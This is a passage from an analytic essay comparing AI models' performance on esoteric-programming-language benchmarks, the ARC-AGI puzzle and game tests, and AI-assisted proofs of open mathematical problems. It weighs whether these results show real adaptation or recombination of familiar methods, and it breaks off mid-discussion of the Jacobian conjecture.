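A program counted as correct only if it passed all six tests. The five models were GPT-5.4 on its "xhigh" effort setting, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. In Python, GPT-5.4 and Gemini solved all 80 problems, and Kimi and Qwen missed one each. The best result in an esoteric language was in Befunge-98, where GPT-5.4 solved nine problems (11.2%). No model solved a problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels in any of the five esoteric languages, and none solved any problem in Whitespace.

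Several attempts to help the models made little difference. Three worked examples in the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points. If examples had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time (p = 0.505). The examples also seem to have given away answers to some test problems. Sharma and Chopra say they revealed no answers, but the examples they list have the same numbers and titles as three of the 80 problems in each language. If these are the same problems, a model could have scored 3.8% by copying, and most models scored no higher than that.

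The best of the five methods, which produced the 11.2%, let the model run its program, see the results and revise its answer up to five times. Adding a second model to criticise the code did not improve on this.

The errors varied by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote programs that ran but gave wrong results, for example because the pointer was one cell off. In the other three languages, 70 to 100% of its attempts broke the language's rules and never started. Sharma and Chopra attribute this to how little code exists in those languages, but concede that proving it would require a controlled experiment.

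### The same problems with tools

Three months later, Sharma and colleagues, from the same group, gave the problems to coding agents. GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 99.7% of them. The table shows the percentage of problems each agent solved in each language and its score on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
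| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

The results were stable. In two repeat runs, no agent's score in any language changed by more than two problems out of 80.

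The contrast between the two studies is starkest for GPT-5.4, which took part in both. In the four languages they have in common, it solved at most 16 of 320 problems in the first study, even if we take its best method in each language. In the second, it solved 319. The model and the problems were the same, so the cause must lie in the conditions, which differed in many ways:

| | EsoLang-Bench | Follow-up with agents |
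|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.4 xhigh, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 xhigh, GPT-5.4 mini, three Claude models, Kimi K2.5 |
| Languages | five | four; Unlambda left out because its interpreter was slow |
| Harness | none; every model reached in the same way | Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, depending on the model |
| Other tools | none | file editor, command line, ordinary programming languages |
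| Running the program | not at all, or once after each answer | as often as the agent liked, on inputs it made up |
| View of the tests | none, or full inputs and expected outputs after a failed attempt | never the inputs or expected outputs |
| Attempts | one answer, or one and up to five revisions | up to three submissions |
| Memory | each problem on its own | all 80 in one session, with files kept throughout |
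| Instructions | a manual with examples; reply only with code | a short reference card; test thoroughly and use all three submissions |
| Length limit | 32,000 tokens per answer | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns |
| Randomness of output | low, fixed setting | each harness's default |
| Headline figure | best score in any one language | average over four languages |

Most of these changes made the task easier, but one made it harder. In the first study, a model that received feedback saw the tests it had to pass, while the agents had to come up with their own. Because so much changed at once, the comparison can't show how much each change mattered. It does show that GPT-5.4 could do better in an unfamiliar language than the 11.2% it reached with no tools and at most a few corrections.

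Kimi K2.5, the other model in both studies, gained much less from the new conditions. Counted in the same way, it went from 3 of the 320 problems to 36, and 25 of those 36 were in Whitespace. However, the settings Sharma and colleagues list for it are for "kimi-k2-thinking", a different model, so the two studies may not have tested the same one.

The results also suggest that a language's difficulty for models depends less on how rare it is than on how much bookkeeping it requires. Of the four languages, Brainfuck has by far the most public projects, yet the six agents solved only 35% of the problems in it on average. They solved 48% in Shakespeare, the rarest of the four, and 84% in Whitespace. Unlike Brainfuck, Whitespace has built-in commands for adding, multiplying and reading whole numbers.

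On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks all come from Python projects, the six agents score within seven points of each other. Their averages in the esoteric languages range from 11% to nearly 100%. Kimi K2.5 scores almost as well as GPT-5.4 on the Python bugs but solves about a ninth as many of the esoteric problems. Skill at familiar code is therefore a poor predictor of how well an agent will do in an unfamiliar language. This may be partly because SWE-bench Verified no longer separates good models well, particularly if they have memorized some of the fixes.

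### Programs that write programs

The strongest agents owed much of their success to the Python programs that wrote Brainfuck for them. Sharma and colleagues call this method metaprogramming, and nothing in the instructions suggested it. A very small version of such a generator might look like this:

```python
def go(a, b):
    return ">" * (b - a) + "<" * (a - b)

def move(a, b):
    return "[-" + go(a, b) + "+" + go(b, a) + "]"
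```

The first function produces the arrows needed to get from cell `a` to cell `b`. (Python treats a negative number of arrows as none.) The second produces a loop that empties one cell into another, starting with the pointer at `a`. For example, `move(0, 3)` gives `[->>>+<<<]`. The agent no longer has to count arrows, and once `move` is correct, it works wherever the agent uses it. The agent can then build functions that copy a number, compare two numbers or print a result, and use those to write the solution.

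Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand. The fourth problem was to add two whole numbers, and its first submission, 1,884 characters long, failed. Opus then wrote a generator that produced Brainfuck code with a separate cell for each decimal digit and another for the sign. The resulting program was 24,500 characters long and passed all six tests. Opus kept using and extending the generator for the rest of the session, which made later problems less work. GPT-5.4 independently arrived at much the same design, with named memory cells and a record of where the pointer was.

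Before attempting the first Whitespace problem, Opus wrote an 84-line program to translate readable commands such as "push" and "add" into spaces, tabs and line breaks. In the first study, models asked to write Whitespace directly had kept adding visible characters, which made their programs invalid. Sharma and colleagues say on their project page that agents solved Whitespace without such a program, which contradicts the appendix of their paper. Either way, an inability to understand the language's rules can't explain the earlier score of zero.

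In a transcript of another session, where looser rules let the agent skip problems and come back to them, Opus adapted its methods as well as its notation. The textbook way to find the least common multiple of two numbers is to multiply them and divide by their greatest common divisor. Opus chose to divide first to keep the intermediate numbers small. When its arrangement of memory cells became unmanageable, it switched to dividing by repeated subtraction.

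For another problem, Opus had to check whether one word is a rotation of another, as "tops" is of "stop". The elegant solution is to write one word twice and search for the other in the doubled text. Opus had no routine for searching within text, so it tried each rotation in turn and compared the letters.

### Banning the generators

Sharma and colleagues tested whether generators caused the high scores by banning them for the two strongest agents. In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Opus fell from 64 to 27. Scores in Befunge-98 also dropped sharply.

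The paper's main text says that everything apart from the ban stayed the same, but according to its appendix, the researchers enforced the ban by taking away the command line. The agents' instructions for testing a program were commands to type there, so the ban may also have made testing harder, which could explain part of the drop.

Even so, 29 problems is far more than the five GPT-5.4 solved in Brainfuck in the first study. An agent that had to write every character itself could solve about a third of the problems, given a long session and several submissions.

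In another experiment, the researchers told the agents which language to write their generators in. GPT-5.4 solved 79 Brainfuck problems with Python, 77 with JavaScript and 79 with Rust. Opus solved 64, 63 and 55, respectively. The agents therefore needed a language they knew well, but not necessarily Python.

### Advice and ready-made code

If the strongest agents succeeded because they had a good idea, telling the others about it should help. Sharma and colleagues gave three weaker agents a page or so of written advice, based mainly on how Opus had worked. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers digit by digit, test negative numbers and zero, and correct the generator instead of patching its output. In a second version, the agents also got a small library of working code. The Brainfuck library included functions for arranging memory, doing arithmetic and printing numbers,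 and the Befunge-98 library was a simulator for checking programs. Neither library contained a solution to any of the problems.

| Agent and language | Problems solved alone | With advice | With advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
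| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The advice made almost no difference, but the library raised Sonnet to Opus's level in Brainfuck and well above it in Befunge-98. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini evidently could follow the plan but couldn't write the code for its parts. Haiku couldn't use the parts even when it was given them.

However, these problems are hard in Brainfuck mostly because programs must read, add and print numbers of several digits. With a library that handles this, the rest is close to ordinary programming. Sonnet's jump from 12 to 64 is therefore good evidence that it had been stuck on these operations, but weaker evidence that it had learned to cope with an unfamiliar language.

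More chances to test didn't make up for the missing skill. When agents were allowed anywhere from three runs per problem to unlimited runs, Opus improved with the extra runs, but Haiku stayed near the bottom throughout. Writing more doesn't explain Opus's lead either, since it solved all of the first 20 problems in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 with fewer tokens than Sonnet used.

### Adapting to the new or returning to the familiar

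A sceptic can argue that the agents never really worked in an unfamiliar language. All 80 problems have standard solutions, which the models already knew in Python. Compilers translate programs from one language to another, and they are a standard topic in computer science degrees. The agents reduced the unfamiliar part to a few small routines and did everything else in Python. When they had to write Brainfuck directly, they failed on most of the problems. On this view, the agents recombined what they already knew in an impressive way, and got as far as they did by avoiding what they didn't know.

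The opposite view is that finding such a route is what adapting means. Nobody gave the strongest agents a compiler or told them to build one. They had to notice that writing by hand wasn't working, design a way to represent numbers that fit Brainfuck's small cells, and find their own mistakes by testing. If recalling a familiar idea were all it took, the written advice containing that idea should have been enough for the weaker agents.

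The second argument is stronger as far as the language is concerned. Building and debugging a generator whose output runs to 24,500 characters takes more than lightly adapting something familiar. The models may have seen similar generators for Brainfuck, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the languages were absent from the training data. But exposure to Brainfuck generators would not easily explain why the same approach worked in Befunge-98, which has a completely different structure and only 86 tagged projects on GitHub.

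The sceptic is right, however, that every problem had a known algorithm, so neither study tested whether a model can find a method that nobody has taught it.

For part (a), the answer depends heavily on the agent. Given tools, GPT-5.4 scored practically as well in languages that hardly anyone uses as it did in Python, while Kimi K2.5 fell from nearly 99% in Python to 11% in those languages. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. GPT-5.4 came within one problem of a perfect score, so the existing problems are too easy to measure how much its successors have improved.

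The strategy also requires that the agent have a full description of the language, be able to run a program and see at once whether it works, and know another language in which to build the generator. Many companies have in-house programming languages and configuration formats that meet these conditions, and Sharma and colleagues chose esoteric languages as a stand-in for them. A model that cannot test its output is closer to the situation in the first study.

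### What a human programmer would do

A human programmer would probably write a generator too, because typing 24,500 characters of Brainfuck by hand is tedious and would almost certainly lead to a mistake. Programmers often build tools to avoid such work, and we don't usually take that as a lack of skill. If using Python to write Brainfuck shows that an agent can't handle Brainfuck, most professional programmers would fail by the same standard.

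Neither study reports how well people do on these problems. The closest thing to a human result is in the first, where one of the two authors wrote correct solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using the same documentation as the models. Sharma and Chopra conclude that the documentation was sufficient and that the models failed because the languages were outside their training distribution. But the author could run programs in an interpreter while solving the problems. Two of the models' five methods didn't allow this, and the other three stopped after five revisions. The author's conditions were closer to those of the agents, the best of which solved nearly everything. Sharma and Chopra rightly present this exercise as a check that the problems are solvable and make no claim about how a typical programmer would do.

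For a fair comparison, researchers would need to test newcomers to Brainfuck under the same conditions as the agents and record who builds a generator and when. To separate unfamiliarity from difficulty, they would also need a newly invented language that is no harder to write than Python. Both papers suggest inventing a language for future work. If agents did well in the easy new language but badly in Brainfuck, Brainfuck's design would be the cause, but if they did badly in both, unfamiliarity would be more likely.

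## Working out unknown rules in puzzles and games

The agents that wrote Brainfuck had a reference card for the language and knew what each program had to do. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests provide less of this information. In versions 1 and 2, the solver has to infer a rule from examples. In version 3, the player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both.

### Grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, every "before" grid might have several blue shapes on a black background, and every "after" grid might show the largest one turned red. Given a new grid with four blue shapes, the solver would have to turn the largest one red. The ARC Prize Foundation says that people take about 30 seconds per puzzle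 on average.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same format but requires several rules at once, and people take about five minutes per puzzle. For example, a small key in one corner might pair numbers of holes with colours. The solver would have to give each shape the colour for its number of holes, then delete any shape that touches the edge. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the average person's accuracy at 76% on version 1 and 60% on version 2.

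In May 2025, o3 scored 53% on version 1 of ARC-AGI and 3% on version 2, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which treats scores below 5% as noise. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 98.5% on version 1 and 95.8% on version 2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Much cheaper systems have also caught up. The foundation runs a yearly competition in which entries must work offline on limited hardware. The best 2025 entry scored 24% on version 2, at $0.20 per puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results announced on 4 December 2026. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25% and won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

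One entry, a model with just 76 million parameters trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. A network that small can hold very little general knowledge, so specialised training can apparently get a system quite far on these puzzles. High scores on version 2 are therefore weaker evidence of general reasoning than they appear.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, contains 135 turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

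In the game cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips or pours paint. The player has to realise that the picture in the top left corner is a target to copy, and that the container must face the right way before the paint goes in. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished it.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet, with a small risk of leaks. It keeps the last 55 for its competition.

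### The scoring formula

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the paper gives the formula

*level score* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is the human baseline for that level. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. A model that also takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. Squaring makes wandering expensive. The foundation also stops a model when it has used five times the baseline on a level.

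The cap limits the reward for being faster than people. The printed formula allows up to 1.15², or 132%, for a single level, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%. The difference hardly matters, because a second cap prevents a game's score from exceeding the weighted share of levels completed.

Each level is weighted by its number, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. Suppose a model playing a five-level game matches the baseline on levels 1 and 3, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and never finishes level 4. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1)/15, or 30%. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

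The baseline comes from members of the public whom the ARC Prize Foundation tested in San Francisco. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that each person had one attempt at each game and received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game solved. Most games had about ten players. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. The foundation originally used the second-best player's count, but decided in April that this gave too much weight to lucky early choices.

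The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. But in its data on the public games, the easier ones, people finished only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%. A score of 100% therefore means finishing every game at the pace of the typical successful player, which few if any individuals would manage.

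### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table shows scores on the semi-private games. The "provider adapter" is a second harness that preserves a model's private reasoning between moves. The standard-harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal, and the rest come from the foundation. The foundation doesn't say on its results page which harness it used for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it was presumably the adapter.

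| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

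The spring scores were even worse than they look. In a game with six levels, finishing only the first at the baseline pace earns 1/21 of the points, or 4.8%. A model could average 0.43% by doing that in one game out of eleven and completing no levels in the other ten.

To find out why, the foundation studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, along with the models' written reasoning. Coding agents compared the reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three types of failure.

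The most common failure was that a model identified what an action did but didn't work out how to use it to reach the goal. By its sixth move in the game cd82, Opus had identified that one key turned the container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two actions into a plan for copying the target.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as though it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks. Models mistook other games for Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

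In other cases, a model won a level without understanding why. Opus finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The mistaken identities are what we should expect from a system that adapts familiar patterns, and they are some of the best evidence for part (a) from 2026. We should be cautious, though, because GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a special run that asked it to explain itself, not from the run that produced its score, and the harness may have caused some of the confusion.

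### What the harness remembers

After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, OpenAI examined how the foundation had tested it and reported two problems in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 frames, and some levels take more than that.

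OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and, instead of deleting older material, had the model summarise it, a method called compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. In the spring, GPT-5.5 had kept changing its theory of a single game, from Tetris to Frogger to Pong. A person who forgot their thoughts after every key press would do the same, so poor memory may explain part of what looked like poor reasoning.

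The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet's response. He ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. Companies may then use different settings, which he considers acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The foundation now publishes results from both harnesses, but still thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should succeed in the standard one. It defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person.

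ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much memory matters. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. Constantin (2026) cites this as evidence for the claim in her headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. She also points out that many reports, including one by her own publication, compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness.

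She is right about that comparison, but the headline goes too far. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra. With reasoning preserved, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder semi-private ones. The harness alone can't explain either increase.

The "none" setting may also be misleading, because Astra may still be thinking when it uses it. In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none" but only 17.5% at low effort. A plausible explanation is that a model with no private reasoning thinks in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps. In the adapter, the run at "none" also cost more than the one at high effort.

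Harnesses designed for the games can raise scores much further. On the 25 public games, Sol scored 85.1% with the coding harness from *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) and 95.35% with the one from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. The second score benefits from retries, since the researchers used a higher effort setting to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

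The foundation doesn't count scores on public games, because designers can tailor a harness to games they have seen. It asked researchers to build general harnesses using three public games and then tried them on the rest. In a version of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, Opus scored 0% with or without the harness.

The December competition provides better evidence that harnesses can work on unseen games. Tufa Labs won the version 3 track, scoring 72.56% with a system that runs offline on new games. The leading commercial models got similar scores with the standard harness, although on different games. No team has won the track's $700,000 Grand Prize.

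### Fewer actions than people

Astra, playing in the adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected models to need far more actions than people, even in games the models could solve. It found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

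This is strong evidence that models don't solve unfamiliar games only by trying everything. The baseline also leaves out people who gave up on a level, which makes the standard harder to beat. However, only moves count, and a model can think for any length of time between them. The foundation paid its testers for finishing games, not for using fewer moves, and the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. People might have used fewer moves if they'd had more time and a reason to be careful.

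Astra played efficiently but was also expensive to run. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Code as a way to test guesses

Astra's notes looked a lot like code. In a game with adjustable arms of different colours, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record the order in which to change the arms coloured 8 and 10. In another game, it kept a turn counter along with its position, the direction it was facing and whether it was carrying anything. The foundation says other models also take notes like this, but less precisely.

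In a separate test, the foundation used a harness called PRO-LONG, which let Astra run programs. Astra built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes. It then added one for combat, one for the patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened on the screen.

Code fluency can't fully explain the scores. GPT-5.4 solved nearly every Brainfuck and Whitespace problem when it had tools, but it scored 0.2% on these games in March, without tools. Astra's 99.9% doesn't show that running programs is necessary, because the adapter's additional features are for memory. Training on code may have taught Astra to write compact notes, but nobody seems to have tested whether it would do worse with notes in ordinary prose.

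Code probably matters more when a model can run it. A game gives almost no feedback before the end of a level. But if a model writes its theory of the rules as a program, the program can predict the next frame, and the model can check that prediction after every move. This turns an open-ended puzzle into a series of checkable tasks, the kind that reinforcement learning trains models to do. The harness of Zeng and colleagues works this way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a similar competition entry built on an open model. Its agents test their guesses in short batches of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. The entry scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for the version 3 track.

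The model still has to come up with a theory worth testing and choose moves that will test it. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (May 2026) reports that its system could build useful programs but was not yet reliable at exploring or comparing alternatives, so for that system, at least, writing the code was not the main difficulty.

### Training for the test

The most serious doubt is that companies may have trained their models on similar games. A developer could generate thousands of games with the same grid and keys, as the foundation suspects developers did with the earlier puzzles. A colour code revealed Gemini 3's exposure to those puzzles, but a similar clue would be harder to find in Astra because OpenAI hides the model's reasoning, even from the foundation.

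The foundation tried to make this kind of training less useful. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public puzzles for every private one, but in ARC-AGI-3 the private games outnumber the public ones by more than four to one. The designers also deliberately made the private games different from the public ones.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all passed 97% within ten weeks, which could mean that their models had become better at reasoning or that all three had prepared for the same test. Success on the older puzzles also doesn't reliably predict success in the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% and 72.44%. The gap between their ARC-AGI-3 scores could come from training on similar games, more general training as an agent, or the harness.

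Even if the companies did train on similar games, Astra still had to discover the rules of each private game. It would have had practice exploring small grid worlds, like an experienced puzzle-game player. By Chollet's standard, the result would in that case be weaker evidence of intelligence, because the developers would have anticipated the type of task. But it would still be hard to attribute the result to recalling or lightly adapting a known solution, unless the private games were much more alike than their designers intended.

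The result also challenges the foundation's argument in April that reasoning models can automate a field only if they know a lot about it and can get exact feedback on their answers. The foundation said human reasoning doesn't have these limits. The games were built to require no specialist knowledge, and they give little feedback. Astra's success suggests that the limits were less strict than the foundation thought, unless training on similar games made up for the lack of knowledge and feedback.

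### Right answers from the wrong rule

In 2025, Melanie Mitchell and other researchers at the Santa Fe Institute gave o3 and other models simple puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI-1 and asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the puzzles were in text form, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their rules relied on surface features much more often than people's did. When the puzzles were images, the models' answers were much less accurate, though the models often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it.

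Grids in text form represent colours as numbers, which can give a model a shortcut. Suppose the intended rule is to keep the topmost object, but that object also has the highest colour number in every example. A model that keeps the object with the highest number gets the right answer without using position.

This is a good reason to be cautious about scores on the first two versions, where a puzzle may have only one grid to solve. It is a weaker objection to near-perfect scores on version 3, because a false rule tends to fail on later levels. Opus's teleporting theory worked on the first level of ka59 but failed on the second. A theory that gets a model through every level, in fewer moves than most successful players need, must be close to the real rules, at least for the situations that arise in the game. The Santa Fe study also used models from 2025, so it would be useful to repeat it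 with current ones.

### What the games leave out

The foundation doesn't regard Astra as an AGI, and when it launched ARC-AGI-3 it said that a perfect score would not prove a system was one. It describes the test as tightly bounded. Every game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

This makes experiments unusually easy and informative. A player can find out what a key does by pressing it once, and can often undo the move. A manager who cuts a price to see whether sales rise can't undo the attempt, and learns little from it because the weather or a competitor may have affected the result. Players can also take time to think between moves. Success in these games is good evidence that a model can discover rules when it can test them quickly, but much weaker evidence that it can do so where feedback is slow or noisy.

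The foundation says it is looking at ways to measure open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. According to Faisal, it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. These tasks will be harder to score than the games in version 3, which each have a winning state chosen in advance, because the scoring must also account for good answers that the designers never thought of.

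## What AI proofs of open problems show

The designers of an ARC-AGI-3 game always know how to win it. An open problem in mathematics has no such answer on file, so AI proofs of open problems offer a simple argument against the view that models only recall what they have read:

1. If nobody has solved a problem, no training data contains its solution.
2. Language models have settled problems that nobody had solved.
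3. Therefore, language models can do more than recall finished solutions.

The argument is valid, and results from 2026 put its second premise beyond doubt, but it shows only that the models didn't recall a complete answer. A model might still have combined several published methods it knew from training in a way nobody had tried. The argument also doesn't show how often models succeed, so it can't refute the claim in part (a) that they do less well on new problems than on familiar ones.

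A problem's history can help show whether a light adaptation of published work might have been enough to solve it. If hundreds of specialists have worked on a conjecture for decades, one of them would probably have thought of such an adaptation. If the conjecture appeared in an obscure paper and hardly anyone worked on it, the fact that it was open is much weaker evidence that a light adaptation wouldn't work.

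### Telling discovery from retrieval

The first premise can be false, because "open" often means only that nobody has noticed a solution. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of conjectures across more than 1,500 papers, and Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. On 31 October 2025, the site listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), "open" here roughly means that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution without finding one.

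In January 2026, Tony Feng, Trieu Trinh and colleagues reported the results of trying Google's Gemini on 700 of these open conjectures. Their system, Aletheia, writes proofs in ordinary language, checks them and revises them. An automatic screening discarded most of the output, and human experts evaluated the rest. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, counts 13 conjectures as addressed, five with solutions that seemed new and eight with solutions already in the literature. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives four and nine, so the two seem to classify one problem differently.

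The 1.9% figure (13 of 700) doesn't measure Aletheia's success rate at proving things, because it counts finding an old paper as a success and an unknown number of the 700 problems were not really open.

The eight old solutions matter most for the argument, because a model may have read a solution that the website's users overlooked. GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems that same month, and some of the problems turned out to have published solutions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that one of them, number 397, had been a question in China's selection test for the 2012 International Mathematical Olympiad.

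Checking whether an AI system discovered a solution or retrieved it requires searching the literature again once the solution is known, when it is clearer what to look for. After an AI system called Aristotle solved Erdős problem 728, a forum user known as KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems credited to AI, searched and found none. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) concedes that nobody can prove that no earlier paper contains the solution. Even if the solution was new, it may not have required much originality, since *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes the problem as minor and says that it was solved with known methods.

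The first doubt, that a proof had already been published, mostly doesn't apply to famous problems. Number theorists, for example, would be very unlikely to miss a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The four best-known cases of 2026 still differ in how much of the solution was new.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with unit spacing, each point has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2*n* pairs. But each point has 12 neighbours at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5² adds eight slanted directions to the four straight ones. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1 and gives about 6*n* pairs. Larger grids allow distances with even more neighbours. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. He thought that for every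 positive δ, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1+δ) for all large enough *n*.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model proved him wrong. It showed that, for some fixed δ, there are arrangements of arbitrarily many points that exceed his limit.

People gave the model the question, and it produced the disproof. Quanta Magazine describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that solved the problem in one shot. When the magazine asked Bubeck whether a proof checker such as Lean had helped, he said the proof came from the model's own chain of thought. Lean is a programming language in which every step of a proof is explicit, down to the axioms. A small program called a kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's argument, according to The Decoder. A Lean version of 1.2 million lines, written with human involvement,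 followed in July, according to Lean's website.

Bubeck's comment describes how the model worked, not how original the disproof was. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that "we are in wondrous times" but kept to his view that models work by approximate retrieval, combining reasoning steps they have seen elsewhere. The disproof counts less against this view than against a cruder version, in which a model writes whatever papers on a problem usually say. Decades of papers presumably repeated Erdős's conjecture, so such a model would have tried to prove it.

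### The Jacobian conjecture

On 20 July, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps made of polynomials. One such map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). We can undo it by subtracting the square of the second number in the output from the first. More generally, we can undo a map close to a given point if its Jacobian determinant, a quantity calculated from the map's derivatives, isn't zero there. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, we can undo the whole map with polynomials.

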